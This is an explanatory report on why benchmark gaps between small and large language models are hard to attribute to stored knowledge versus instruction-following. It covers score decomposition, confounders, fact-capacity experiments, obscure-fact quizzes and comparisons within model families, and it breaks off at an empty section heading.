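# Model Size, Stored Knowledge and Instruction-Following: Why Comparisons Between Large Language Models Are Hard to Interpret

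## What differs between a small and a large language model

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its size is the number of parameters it has, which are the weights set during training. Models in current use range from under one billion parameters to a trillion or more. Larger models usually score higher on tests, but the reason is often unclear because a larger model can usually both produce more facts and follow the prompt more reliably, and either difference raises a score.

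A factual quiz with a fixed answer format tests stored knowledge and instruction-following together. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) puts 9,045 questions to 34 models. Each answer is a list of three to ten items, and the prompt tells the model how to format the list. One question asks which Bruno Mars songs were nominated for the MTV award for best choreography between 2010 and 2024, with Mars as both performer and choreographer. The correct answers are "The Lazy Song", "Treasure" and "Finesse (Remix)". A model scores zero if it names other songs, but also if it names the right three in a running sentence, because the grading program first extracts the list items and a sentence has none.

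Two of the models come from Qwen, a series by the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen 3.5 4B, with 4 billion parameters, scored 5.1 out of 100 for factual accuracy and used the right list format 39.2% of the time. Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B, with 122 billion parameters, scored 18.9 and 82.2%. Both measures depend on a mix of knowledge and instruction-following. The factual score counts only items that the grading program managed to extract, so bad layout lowers it. A list with fewer than three items fails the format check, so a model that can recall only two of the songs may lose the format mark because it doesn't know a third.

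How much formatting affects a score depends heavily on the test. *KLEAR* (2026) sorts 5,808 wrong answers to Korean benchmark questions by cause and attributes only 262 of them, under 5%, to missing or invalid output. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long chains of simple steps, reports more format failures in smaller models but finds that they were not the main source of error. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports a much larger effect on a multiple-choice test made of symbols. One model with 70 billion parameters scored 33.5% when it received the bare text and 80.5% when the same questions were wrapped in its chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The weights were identical in both runs, so stored knowledge cannot explain the 47-point difference.

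The grading method can also cause a model to lose marks for a fact it knows. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, exact-match scoring rejected the correct answer "the entire limb" because the answer key had the same words joined by an underscore. Whether the model failed to follow instructions depends on how clearly the prompt specified the wording.

### The basic terms

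Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training begins with next-token prediction on a very large body of text, and a model with only this training is called a base model. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) explain in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* that this stage gives a model broad knowledge of language and facts, but mainly teaches it to continue text plausibly. A base model given a quiz question may well continue with a second quiz question. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of requests and good responses, which is called instruction tuning. Post-training means all training after next-token prediction, including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs over others.

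Parametric knowledge means the facts that a model can produce from its weights alone, without finding them in the prompt. Saying that a model "knows" a fact is shorthand for this. Instruction-following means doing what the prompt asks, in the form it asks for, whether or not the content is correct. If a prompt asks for a single letter and the correct answer is C, a model that replies "B" has followed the instruction, but a model that replies with a correct and well-argued paragraph has not.

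Stored knowledge and instruction-following both tend to rise with model size, though at different rates and not always together. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), for instance, scores for stored facts rose about twice as steeply with size as scores for linguistic competence. Farajidizaji and Raina told five Qwen models to pick a *wrong* option on reading-comprehension questions. On questions each could answer correctly under the ordinary instruction, the smallest model still picked the right option about 96% of the time, and the largest about 4%. In *ListQA*, the two abilities did not rise together in Mistral's Ministral models. From 3 to 14 billion parameters, their factual score rose from 3.3 to 7.2, while their format score stayed at about 46%.

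The Qwen and Ministral comparisons each use models from a single family, a set of models in several sizes that one developer releases together, with a similar architecture and training recipe. This removes only some of the differences between small and large models.

### How a gap of 46 points divides

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, describe performance as a product of two things in the loose sense: what the model knows, and whether it can interpret and carry out the task as given. Taking "product" literally gives the simplest possible model of a test score:

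score = share of answers known × share of prompts obeyed

Suppose a small model has stored 60% of the answers and follows the instructions in 50% of the prompts. Its score is 0.60 × 0.50, or 30%. A large model that has stored 80% of the answers and follows the instructions in 95% of the prompts scores 76%. The scores alone don't show how much of the 46-point gap comes from stored knowledge.

Raising the small model's knowledge to the large model's level, with instruction-following unchanged, takes its score from 30% to 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%, so knowledge accounts for 10 points. Raising instruction-following then adds the other 36. In the opposite order, better instruction-following takes the small model from 30% to 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%, a gain of 27 points, and the extra knowledge adds the remaining 19. Knowledge therefore accounts for 10 points or 19 depending on the order, and there is no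 arithmetical reason to prefer either figure.

The 9-point discrepancy is an interaction between the gain in knowledge and the gain in instruction-following. It equals their product, 0.20 × 0.45, and appears only when both change, because a model needs both the relevant fact and the ability to follow the prompt to answer correctly.

| Way of dividing the 46 points | Knowledge | Instruction-following | Interaction |
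|---|---|---|---|
| Change knowledge first | 10 | 36 | none left over |
| Change instruction-following first | 19 | 27 | none left over |
| Keep the interaction separate | 10 | 27 | 9 |
| Average the two orders | 14.5 | 31.5 | none left over |

This problem predates language models. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, shows that the same algebra underlies methods in genetics, demography and economics. When a quantity is a product, its change splits into one term for each factor, with one factor held at its old value and the other at its new value. The averaged row in the table follows the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who in 1955 published a way to divide the difference between two groups' death rates into parts. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, describe two versions of Kitagawa's method, one that uses averages and one that reports the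 interaction as a third component. Averaging stops the result from depending on the order, but it does so by assigning half of the interaction to each factor, which is a convention rather than a finding about the models. Frank also points out that all such splits describe a change exactly but can't identify its causes without added assumptions.

The four percentages assumed here are usually unknown. A model that has stored 60% of the answers and follows the instructions in half the prompts would score 30%, but so would a model that has stored 30% and follows the instructions in every prompt. A single score for each model is therefore not enough to fill in the table, let alone to settle what to do with the 9 points.

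The multiplication also rests on assumptions that may not hold in real tests. The most important is that a model follows the prompt just as often on questions it can answer as on questions it cannot. Without this independence, a small model that can answer 60% of the questions and follows the prompt on 50% could score anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how much the two sets of questions overlap. The large model could score only between 75% and 80%, so the gap could be anywhere from 25 to 70 points. Independence is especially doubtful when following the instruction depends on being able to answer the question. A model that cannot answer a question cannot reliably avoid the right answer or return twice its value.

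A second assumption is that no model answers correctly by luck. On a test with four options, a model that follows the format but does not know the answer will be right a quarter of the time. Including these lucky guesses in the example raises the scores to 35% and about 81%. The gap is still about 46 points, but knowledge now accounts for only about 8 to 14 of them, because guessing makes up for some of the knowledge the small model lacks. The formula also gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong form. Some graders are more lenient, and one that searches the whole reply for the right words will produce a score closer to a measure of knowledge alone.

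### Mediators, rival explanations and confounders

Whether knowledge and instruction-following are a nuisance in a comparison depends on what the comparison is for. Statisticians distinguish between the roles a third factor can play. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, define a mediator as a factor on the causal path between an exposure and an outcome. For example, diet is a mediator if poverty damages the heart partly by worsening people's diet. A confounder is a cause of both the exposure and the outcome. Age raises the risk of both Alzheimer's disease and death, so comparing death rates between people with and without the disease is misleading unless the comparison allows for age. Schuler and colleagues stress that the data generally cannot show which role a factor plays, so researchers have to decide beforehand from their understanding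 of the mechanism.

More parameters let a model store more facts and follow prompts better, and each of these raises its test scores. When a researcher asks how adding parameters affects scores, knowledge and instruction-following are therefore mediators, and holding them constant would remove part of the effect being studied. Someone choosing between two models for a job similarly has no reason to correct for either.

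A researcher may instead want to know whether another ability grows with size, such as reasoning, persuasiveness or skill at judging an argument. Knowledge and instruction-following are then rival explanations for a higher score. A large model may win a reasoning test because it recalled a relevant fact, or because it put its answer where the grader was looking. To learn about reasoning, the researcher has to hold knowledge and instruction-following constant or measure them separately. People often call them confounders, but the word is loose because size helps to produce them, which makes them mediators. Adjusting for them therefore answers a different question, rather than improving the estimate of what size does, as adjusting for a true confounder would.

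Because of the interaction, the effect of size through instruction-following alone also depends on the level at which knowledge is held fixed. In the worked example, that effect is 27 points with knowledge fixed at the small model's 60%, and 36 points with it fixed at the large model's 80%. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives the general rule that when an exposure and a mediator interact, the direct effect differs at each level of the mediator, and subtracting it from the total effect no longer leaves a meaningful indirect effect. An estimate of the effect of size "controlling for knowledge" therefore needs to specify the level of knowledge.

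Other differences between small and large models are confounders in the strict sense, because they vary with size and affect scores but are not caused by adding parameters. The developer's plan and budget determine both these differences and the parameter count. The clearest example is the number of training tokens, which Hu and Frank list for several families. Google's Gemma 7B was trained on 6 trillion tokens and Gemma 2B on 2 trillion, so a gap between their scores reflects three times the text as well as three and a half times the parameters. In the OLMo family, the smaller model was trained on slightly more text than the larger one. If the question is about the decision to build a bigger model, with all that usually comes with that decision, then the extra text is part of the effect rather than a confounder.

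The content of the training text matters as well as its amount. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), an analysis of 92 open models, predicts test scores better when it adds information on data and design to size and token counts. The post-training recipe can also matter more than size when models differ only modestly in size. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correctness margin on one factual quiz of 24.9 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B. The gap followed model family and recipe rather than size, since the Llama model scored far above both the smaller and the larger Qwen model.

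Distillation, the last of these confounders, biases comparisons in the opposite direction. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which can raise its scores well above what its size and ordinary training would have produced. A comparison that ignores this will tend to understate the effect of parameter count.

### Other abilities that vary with size, and the meaning of "size"

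Comparing models only by stored knowledge and instruction-following is a simplification, because reasoning also improves steeply with size. Farajidizaji and Raina tested their five Qwen models on MultiArith, a set of elementary arithmetic word problems that require hardly any stored facts. Under the ordinary instruction, the model with 0.8 billion parameters solved 8.7% of the problems, and the model with 27 billion solved 97.0%.

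Small and large models also differ in how well they use long prompts. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran repeated part of their quiz with the source Wikipedia page in the prompt, so models no longer needed to know the answers. Every model they tried gained at least 34 points, which is good evidence that missing knowledge had been the main obstacle. Larger models still scored higher among three from Mistral that had the same limit on how much of the page they received: 37.6 at 3 billion parameters, 47.7 at 8 billion and 63.5 at 24 billion. Some of the remaining gap may come from list formatting, and some comes from how well the models find the right rows in a long table and filter them. If a score depends on four factors instead of two, there are 24 orders in which to change them, and each order can divide the gap differently among the factors.

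A model's size can mean its total parameters or its active parameters, which are those it uses to process any one token. The two counts are the same in an ordinary, or dense, model, which uses every parameter for every token. They differ in a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces some of its layers with sets of sub-networks, called "experts", and uses a routing function to send each token to only a few of them. Mixtral 8x7B, an example in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), has 47 billion total parameters and about 13 billion active ones. The active count also depends on the counting convention. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 31.75 billion total parameters, of which 3.31 billion are active under one convention and 3.75 billion under another that includes the input embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers.

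The larger Qwen model in the opening comparison is of this kind, and the "A10B" in its name stands for 10 billion active parameters. It is about 30 times the size of the 4-billion model in total parameters, but only two and a half times the size in active parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) finds that the total is the better guide to how many facts a model stores, and "size" in this report means total parameters unless otherwise stated. No one has shown that the total is also the right count for instruction-following or reasoning.

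For many commercial models neither figure is public. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) treats even working out which of two closed models is larger as a research problem. Studies that include the leading models therefore have to compare them without these figures. *From Small to Large* (2026) tests a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on medical questions and finds the larger one ahead on average. One pair is OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-5.6 Luna, whose size is unpublished. Luna led by 10.9 points on multiple-choice questions and by 16.0 when the models had to generate their answers. Another pair is Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, which belongs to a later generation, so the 18.7-point gap between them on multiple choice also reflects any improvements Meta had made in training by then.

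## How stored knowledge grows with size, from controlled training and fact tests

Researchers can isolate the effect of size on stored knowledge by training models on the same text and changing only the parameter count. These experiments show that the number of facts a model can store grows roughly in proportion to its size, if training repeats each fact often enough. In tests of released models, larger models also do better on obscure facts, but the results partly reflect differences in behaviour, such as how readily a model guesses.

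### Counting invented facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a name and chose a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and pronoun at random, then wrote these facts out in English from sentence templates. Because the facts were random, a model could not infer them from anything else it had learned. The researchers also knew exactly how much information there was to store.

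They measured that information in bits. One bit is enough to specify a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among n such options takes log₂ n bits. There were 200 possible birth cities, so a person's birth city carries log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits. A birth date carries 16.04 bits, a university 8.23, a field of study 6.64, an employer 8.04 and a pronoun 1, for a total of about 47.6 bits per person.

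A model earns credit according to the probability it gives to the true answer. If it gives the right city a probability of p, it has stored log₂(200 × p) bits about that city. A model that treats all 200 cities as equally likely gets zero. One that gives the right city an even chance gets 6.64 bits, and one that is certain of it gets the full 7.64. The total for everyone in the data, divided by the number of parameters, is the capacity ratio:

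capacity ratio = N × [log₂(N₀ / eᵃ) + log₂(S₀ / eᵇ)] / P

Here N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes, and P the number of parameters. The terms a and b are the model's average loss on names and on attributes, where loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Because the method reads probabilities directly, a model can get credit for a fact without being able to follow instructions.

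Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on up to 10 million biographies of invented people. The highest capacity ratio was consistently at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3, whatever its depth or width. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters could store 2 billion bits, enough for the attributes of about 42 million such people, and a model with 10 billion parameters could store enough for about 420 million. Both figures are extrapolations, and the larger model is 20 times the size of the largest they trained.

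Quiz scores do not rise in proportion to the number of facts a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li give the example of two Llama models from Meta, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, which scored 48.9% and 63.6% on a world-knowledge benchmark. The larger model scored only 1.3 times as high, but this is weak evidence of how many more facts it stores, because a quiz samples particular facts and the smaller model already has many of them. Extra capacity also adds no knowledge once a model has stored every fact in its training text.

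The figure of 2 bits holds only if each fact appears about 1,000 times in training, though not necessarily in the same words. With 100 exposures it falls to about 1 bit, which halves the number of people in the example to 21 million and 210 million. Useless text in the training data can reduce storage far more. When it outweighed the useful text by seven to one, models stored 20 times less of the useful information at 100 exposures, but only 1.3 times less at 1,000. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia article, cut the 20-fold loss to twofold. Two models of the same size can therefore differ more in how much they have stored than two models whose sizes differ tenfold.

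Storing each parameter in 8 bits after training barely changed the ratio, while storing it in 4 bits cut the ratio to 0.7. The exact ratio is unsettled, since *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter by a different method.

A model can store a fact and still be unable to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li point to earlier experiments in which models that had seen each biography in a single wording could recite it but could answer almost no questions about it. Models that had seen varied wordings could answer such questions after some further training on questions and answers. This report counts a fact that a model can only recite in its original sentence as parametric knowledge, but most quizzes would miss it.

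### Facts inside ordinary training text

Developers train models on far more varied text than biographies. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo model from scratch on 210 billion tokens. They ran ten experiments during that training run, which together replaced 1.8% of the otherwise ordinary text. One experiment inserted 26 million tokens of facts about invented but realistic entities. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to these facts and adjusted how often they would appear in the remaining text. By the end, the model correctly answered 25% of questions about the facts.

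Bordt and Pawelczyk made the same changes to the training text for models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The smaller models were less accurate on the invented facts, although even the smallest answered some questions correctly. All four models were trained on the same invented facts, so a difference in training data cannot explain the gap. Part of the gap could still come from the smaller models being worse at answering questions, which the experiment did not measure separately. By contrast, mathematical reasoning on synthetic problems inserted into the same training text appeared only in models with at least 546 million parameters.

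The same training run shows how leaked test questions can distort a comparison. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted benchmark questions with their answers into the training data. Four repetitions raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19 points. The effect grew with model size. A leaked benchmark can therefore exaggerate a large model's advantage over a small one even when both were trained on the same leaked questions.

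A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between more parameters and more text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so doubling a model's size halves the number of tokens it can be trained on. For instance, a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations is enough to train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 40 million and 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets and looked for the best size at each. They scored each model by the probability it assigned to the correct answer, so formatting could not affect the result.

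The best models for answering factual questions had more parameters than the size that best predicts general text, while the best models for writing code had fewer parameters and were trained on more text. The training text could have caused this difference, since it held about three times as much factual material as code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the share of factual documents from 22% to 85% of the text, and of code from 11% to over 80%, at the smallest compute budget. A larger share of either kind raised the best model size for the matching skill. At equal shares, the best model size was still larger for factual questions than for code.

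This is probably because a programming rule applies to many problems, whereas an arbitrary fact helps only with questions about that fact. If so, training a small model on extra text should narrow its gap with larger models more in programming than in knowledge. Two models with similar coding scores may therefore still differ widely in the facts they store.

### A quiz on obscure facts

Outsiders usually can't count how often a fact appeared in a released model's training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of the company Pine AI, instead uses 1,400 questions that range from common knowledge to facts that almost no model can recall. Many come from Wikidata, a public database, and ask for things like the year a museum opened. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Li left out questions whose answers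 a model could calculate. A second language model marks the replies, so their layout affects the score much less than in *ListQA*.

The quiz has seven tiers of 200 questions each. Li sorted the questions with six "landmark" models of increasing ability. A question belongs to the tier of the first landmark that answers it correctly, and the seventh tier holds the questions that defeated all six. Li dropped questions that a weaker landmark got right and a stronger one got wrong. The first version of the paper appeared in April 2026. The revised version fits a straight line to the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

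score = α × log₁₀(number of parameters) + β

The slope α is 15.9 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in size adds that much on average, and each doubling adds about 4.8 points. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.910). The gain differs sharply between tiers:

| Tier | First landmark to answer correctly | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 7.2 points |
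| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters) | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size unpublished) | 7.7 |
| 7 | none | 2.2 |

Almost every model answers the easiest questions correctly and almost none answers the hardest, so size makes the most difference on questions of medium difficulty. The overall slope of 15.9 is the average of the seven tiers. A quiz drawn only from the fourth tier would have almost twice that slope, and one drawn only from the seventh would have almost none. The slope therefore depends on the choice of questions as well as on the models. The line is also straight partly because Li used models of increasing size to sort the questions.

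Models recall some kinds of facts about famous entities better than others. For the most prominent entities in the Wikidata questions, models supplied the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* attributes the difference to repetition, since people mention a famous bridge thousands of times without saying when it opened. This explanation fits the biography experiments, where capacity depended on how often training repeated each fact.

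### How the estimates of commercial models changed

Li also used the line to estimate the sizes of commercial models from their scores. The first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters. Its scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer. The text stated that a tier's score could fall below zero, but the code raised every negative tier score to zero.

Two outside researchers found the mismatch when they reran the code. The floor mainly helped small models, which guess more often on hard questions. Raising their scores flattened the line, so a given high score implied a much larger model. The researchers also flagged 131 questions, 9.4% of the total, as ambiguous or wrong, often because several people or places shared a name. Removing the floor and those questions lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. The researchers presented this figure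 as evidence that the method was too sensitive to such choices, not as the model's true size.

Li accepted the criticism and published the results under other scoring choices. The estimate for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the penalty, the floor and the set of models used to fit the line. Li concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models and that the paper should have given a range.

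The revised version drops the penalty, so the floor no longer matters. It also removes 89 questions that a new automated check flagged. Its central estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

| | First version, April 2026 | Outside recalculation | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a wrong answer | 1 point | 1 point | none |
| Tier scores raised to zero | yes | no | not needed |
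| Questions | 1,400 | 1,269 | 1,311 |
| Open models used to fit the line | 89 | 89 | 93 |
| R² | 0.917 | 0.815 | 0.910 |
| 90% range, as a factor either way | 3.0 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Central estimate for GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion |

Size predicts recall of obscure facts in all three analyses. But a good fit among open models is weak evidence that an estimate for a closed model is accurate. The first version had the highest R² and also the largest scoring error. Only a few open models have a trillion parameters or more, so the fitted line rests on few data points at the sizes it estimates for the leading commercial models.

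### Total and active parameters

The evidence for counting total rather than active parameters comes from mixture-of-experts models, where the two differ. In the revised version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, total parameters account for 67% of the variation in scores among 41 such models, and active parameters for 41%. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of total parameters, because most of these models have active counts within a narrow range, which limits how much of the variation in scores those counts can explain. In the first version, the percentages were 79 and 51, and the typical error in predicting a model's size was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones.

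Controlled training gives stronger evidence. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters for any one token, but their capacity per total parameter was only 1.3 times lower than that of dense models. If active parameters had set the limit, it would have been about 11 times lower.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained mixture-of-experts models on 125 billion tokens of ordinary text. They increased the number of experts from 8 to as many as 256 while keeping the number used per token fixed, so total parameters grew much faster than active ones. As they added experts, scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose steadily, but scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved only up to a point and could then get worse.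 Models with more active parameters did better on the mathematics problems before the decline began. Reinforcement learning after the main training did not remove the pattern.

Total parameter count is therefore a reasonable measure of size for comparing how many facts models store, but it can be misleading for comparing how well they reason. A mixture-of-experts model may store as many facts as a dense model of the same total size and still reason less well.

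### Recall at a fixed size over time

If developers had learned to store facts more efficiently, recent models would recall more than older models of the same size. Li tested this by adding release date to the regression. In the first version, which covered 96 open models released from 2023 to April 2026, scores at a fixed size fell by 0.10 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The outside researchers who had found the scoring error also tried to overturn this result. They allowed for differences between developers and model families, left out the landmark models, and scored the answers with and without the floor. The trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero in every test.

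The revised version covers 100 models and runs to June 2026. It estimates a gain of 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. A small improvement is still possible. At the top of that interval, a model would match one almost twice its size from a year earlier.

Other abilities have improved much faster. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, compared 29 open base models by what they call capability density:

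density = effective size / actual size

Xiao and colleagues defined a model's density as its effective size divided by its actual size. Effective size is the number of parameters that a reference model would need to reach the same test score. They estimated it by training a series of small reference models and fitting one curve from size to loss and another from loss to score. A 2-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. They found that the highest density achieved doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, matched or beat Mistral 7B, which came out four months earlier and was almost three times as large.

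If obscure facts followed the same law, scores on Li's quiz would rise by about 1.3 points a month at a fixed size, roughly ten times the revised estimate. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* presents this as a falsification of the densing law, which goes too far. Of the five benchmarks Xiao and colleagues used, two test programming, one mathematics and one logical reasoning. The fifth, MMLU, is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects that mainly measures knowledge but does not focus on obscure facts. Xiao and colleagues also tracked the best models at each date, while Li's regression describes the average. Both findings can be true if developers have been getting more reasoning and programming ability out of each parameter without getting more rare facts into it.

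The density figures also include the effect of longer training, and so does the law based on them. Xiao and colleagues define effective size by a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a small model trained on several trillion can have a higher density just because it was trained on more text.

Benchmark scores published by developers show the same split between rare facts and other abilities. Among the models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by 0.58 points a month on MMLU. Scores on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, rose by only 0.03 points a month, although that estimate rests on just ten models. Some of the faster gains could come from training aimed at a particular kind of test rather than from better reasoning.

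### A knowledge test with a different trend

In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced KINA, a knowledge benchmark of 899 questions from 261 academic fields. They tested 42 models, including two generations of Qwen. Among dense models, a tenfold increase in size added 7.6 points in Qwen3 and 14.8 in Qwen3.5. The newer models also did better at similar sizes, with Qwen3.5 27B scoring 39.4% and Qwen3 32B scoring 27.4%.

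This need not contradict the flat trend in Li's quiz, because KINA tests more than recall. Each question presents at least six statements and ten answer options, each a different combination of those statements. To be sure of the answer, a model has to judge the statements correctly and then find the matching combination. If a model judges each of six statements correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right only 26% of the time. At 90% accuracy per statement, that doubles to 53%. Real scores need not follow this arithmetic, because the answer options help a model in practice, but it shows how a modest improvement in knowledge or judgement can produce a large gain in the final score.

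On KINA, web search raised the scores of five leading setups by only 1.5 to 5.2 points, while supplying the source page in *ListQA* added at least 34 points. The comparison is rough because search may not find the right page, but it suggests that missing facts are not the main obstacle for leading models on KINA.

Jin and colleagues suggest that better training data and methods explain the steeper slope, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out differences in post-training. Those differences could matter, since in their own results a version of Qwen3 4B trained to reason at length scored 24.8%, against 21.5% for the standard version. The results therefore show that the newer Qwen models answer KINA's questions better, and that the advantage grows with size, but they do not establish that these models store more facts per parameter.

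### When a model declines to answer

Li's quiz comes closer to measuring stored facts, but its scores also depend on how often a model guesses. Suppose two models have stored the same 20 answers in a tier of 200 questions. One guesses wrongly on the other 180, and the other declines to answer them. If each wrong answer loses a point, the first model scores −80% and the second scores 10%, a 90-point gap due entirely to guessing. Raising negative scores to zero shrinks the gap to 10 points, but it also hides real differences between models that guess at different rates.

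Without a penalty, both models score 10%, but a lucky guess earns a point at no risk, and a cautious model loses credit for any fact it knows but declines to state. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on the revised scoring, and its successor Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%. This drop of 21.5 points is larger than the average gain from a tenfold increase in size. Most of it probably comes from the newer model declining more questions. In the fifth tier, it declined 85% of them, while the older model declined 15%. This explanation is an inference, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered.

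Declining to answer can also be a form of instruction-following. The questions about computer scientists include an instruction to say so if the model does not know the person. A model that follows this instruction more readily has fewer chances to guess correctly. Developers differ widely in how they train this behaviour. On the three hardest tiers, when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining at least 98% of the time. The smallest GPT-5 models did so only 3 to 4% of the time.

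These differences affect the relation between score and size. Before fitting the line, Li excluded models that refused to an extreme degree and models whose post-training had damaged their scores, so the R² of 0.910 describes only models whose behaviour did not obviously distort the result. Reasoning before answering ("thinking" mode) can also change a score. Across 30 comparisons of a model with and without it, thinking raised scores by an average of 2.3 points, but individual results ranged from a loss of 11.0 to a gain of 17.3. Thinking may help a model retrieve a fact, or make it more willing to answer, without adding to what it has stored.

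Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* that a test often measures the knowledge a model expresses rather than the knowledge it has stored. To reduce this problem, their program divides a topic into ever narrower subtopics and asks the model for statements about each until the answers add almost nothing new. It then removes duplicates and statements too vague to count as knowledge. Among Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the larger ones produced more distinct statements. Repeated questioning makes the result less dependent on any single refusal, but the method still relies on the model following the requests. The final check also mainly tests whether a statement is specific and relevant, so a plausible falsehood could be counted as a fact.

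## Comparisons within one model family, before and after instruction tuning

The most common way to isolate the effect of size is to compare only models from one family. This removes many of the differences between developers, but models in a family can still differ in training text, architecture and post-training. Testing each model before and after instruction tuning is a stronger design, because it shows how much of the gap between sizes already existed in the base models. Even then, models of different sizes may still not follow instructions equally well after the same tuning.

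### What models in a family share

*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) pairs a smaller and a larger model from each of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. It gives the usual reason for staying within one family, that doing so reduces variation in architecture, training procedure and tokenization.

Comparisons across developers do not control for differences in training. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2025) tests whether more parameters improve judgements of grammaticality by comparing Google's Bard with OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. Bard and ChatGPT-3.5 did about equally well, which the paper treats as evidence that scaling does not always help. But different companies built them, so a difference in training could have cancelled out a benefit of size. ChatGPT-4 did better than both, but its size is not public. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou,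 Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) lists no parameter count for GPT-4 in its table of 32 models.

The same table shows that some families trained every model on the same amount of text. All four original GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, and all three Llama 2 models on 2 trillion. In the first LLaMA family, the 7B and 13B models were trained on 1 trillion tokens and the 33B and 65B models on 1.4 trillion, so comparing the 13B and 33B models varies the amount of text as well as the size. Extra text for the larger model widens the gap between two models, while distilling the smaller model from the larger one narrows it. A researcher who doesn't know whether either happened cannot tell whether the comparison overstates or understates the effect of size.

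Models with the same brand name may not share an architecture. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) notes that Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use linear attention, which relates tokens to one another with less computation than standard attention, in three of every four attention blocks. The paper's Qwen models therefore differ in architecture as well as size.

A newer generation of models may also be able to read more of the prompt. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned 14 models on long transcripts of psychology experiments. The SmolLM2 models could read at most 8,192 tokens, so 25.0% of the trials did not fit, compared with only 2.5% for the newer SmolLM3. SmolLM3 was also the largest model in its family, so a better score could have come from its size, its generation or its longer reading limit. Oh and Gobet therefore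 based their main conclusions about size on Qwen3 and Llama 3, whose models they ran with a single limit.

### Trends within and across families

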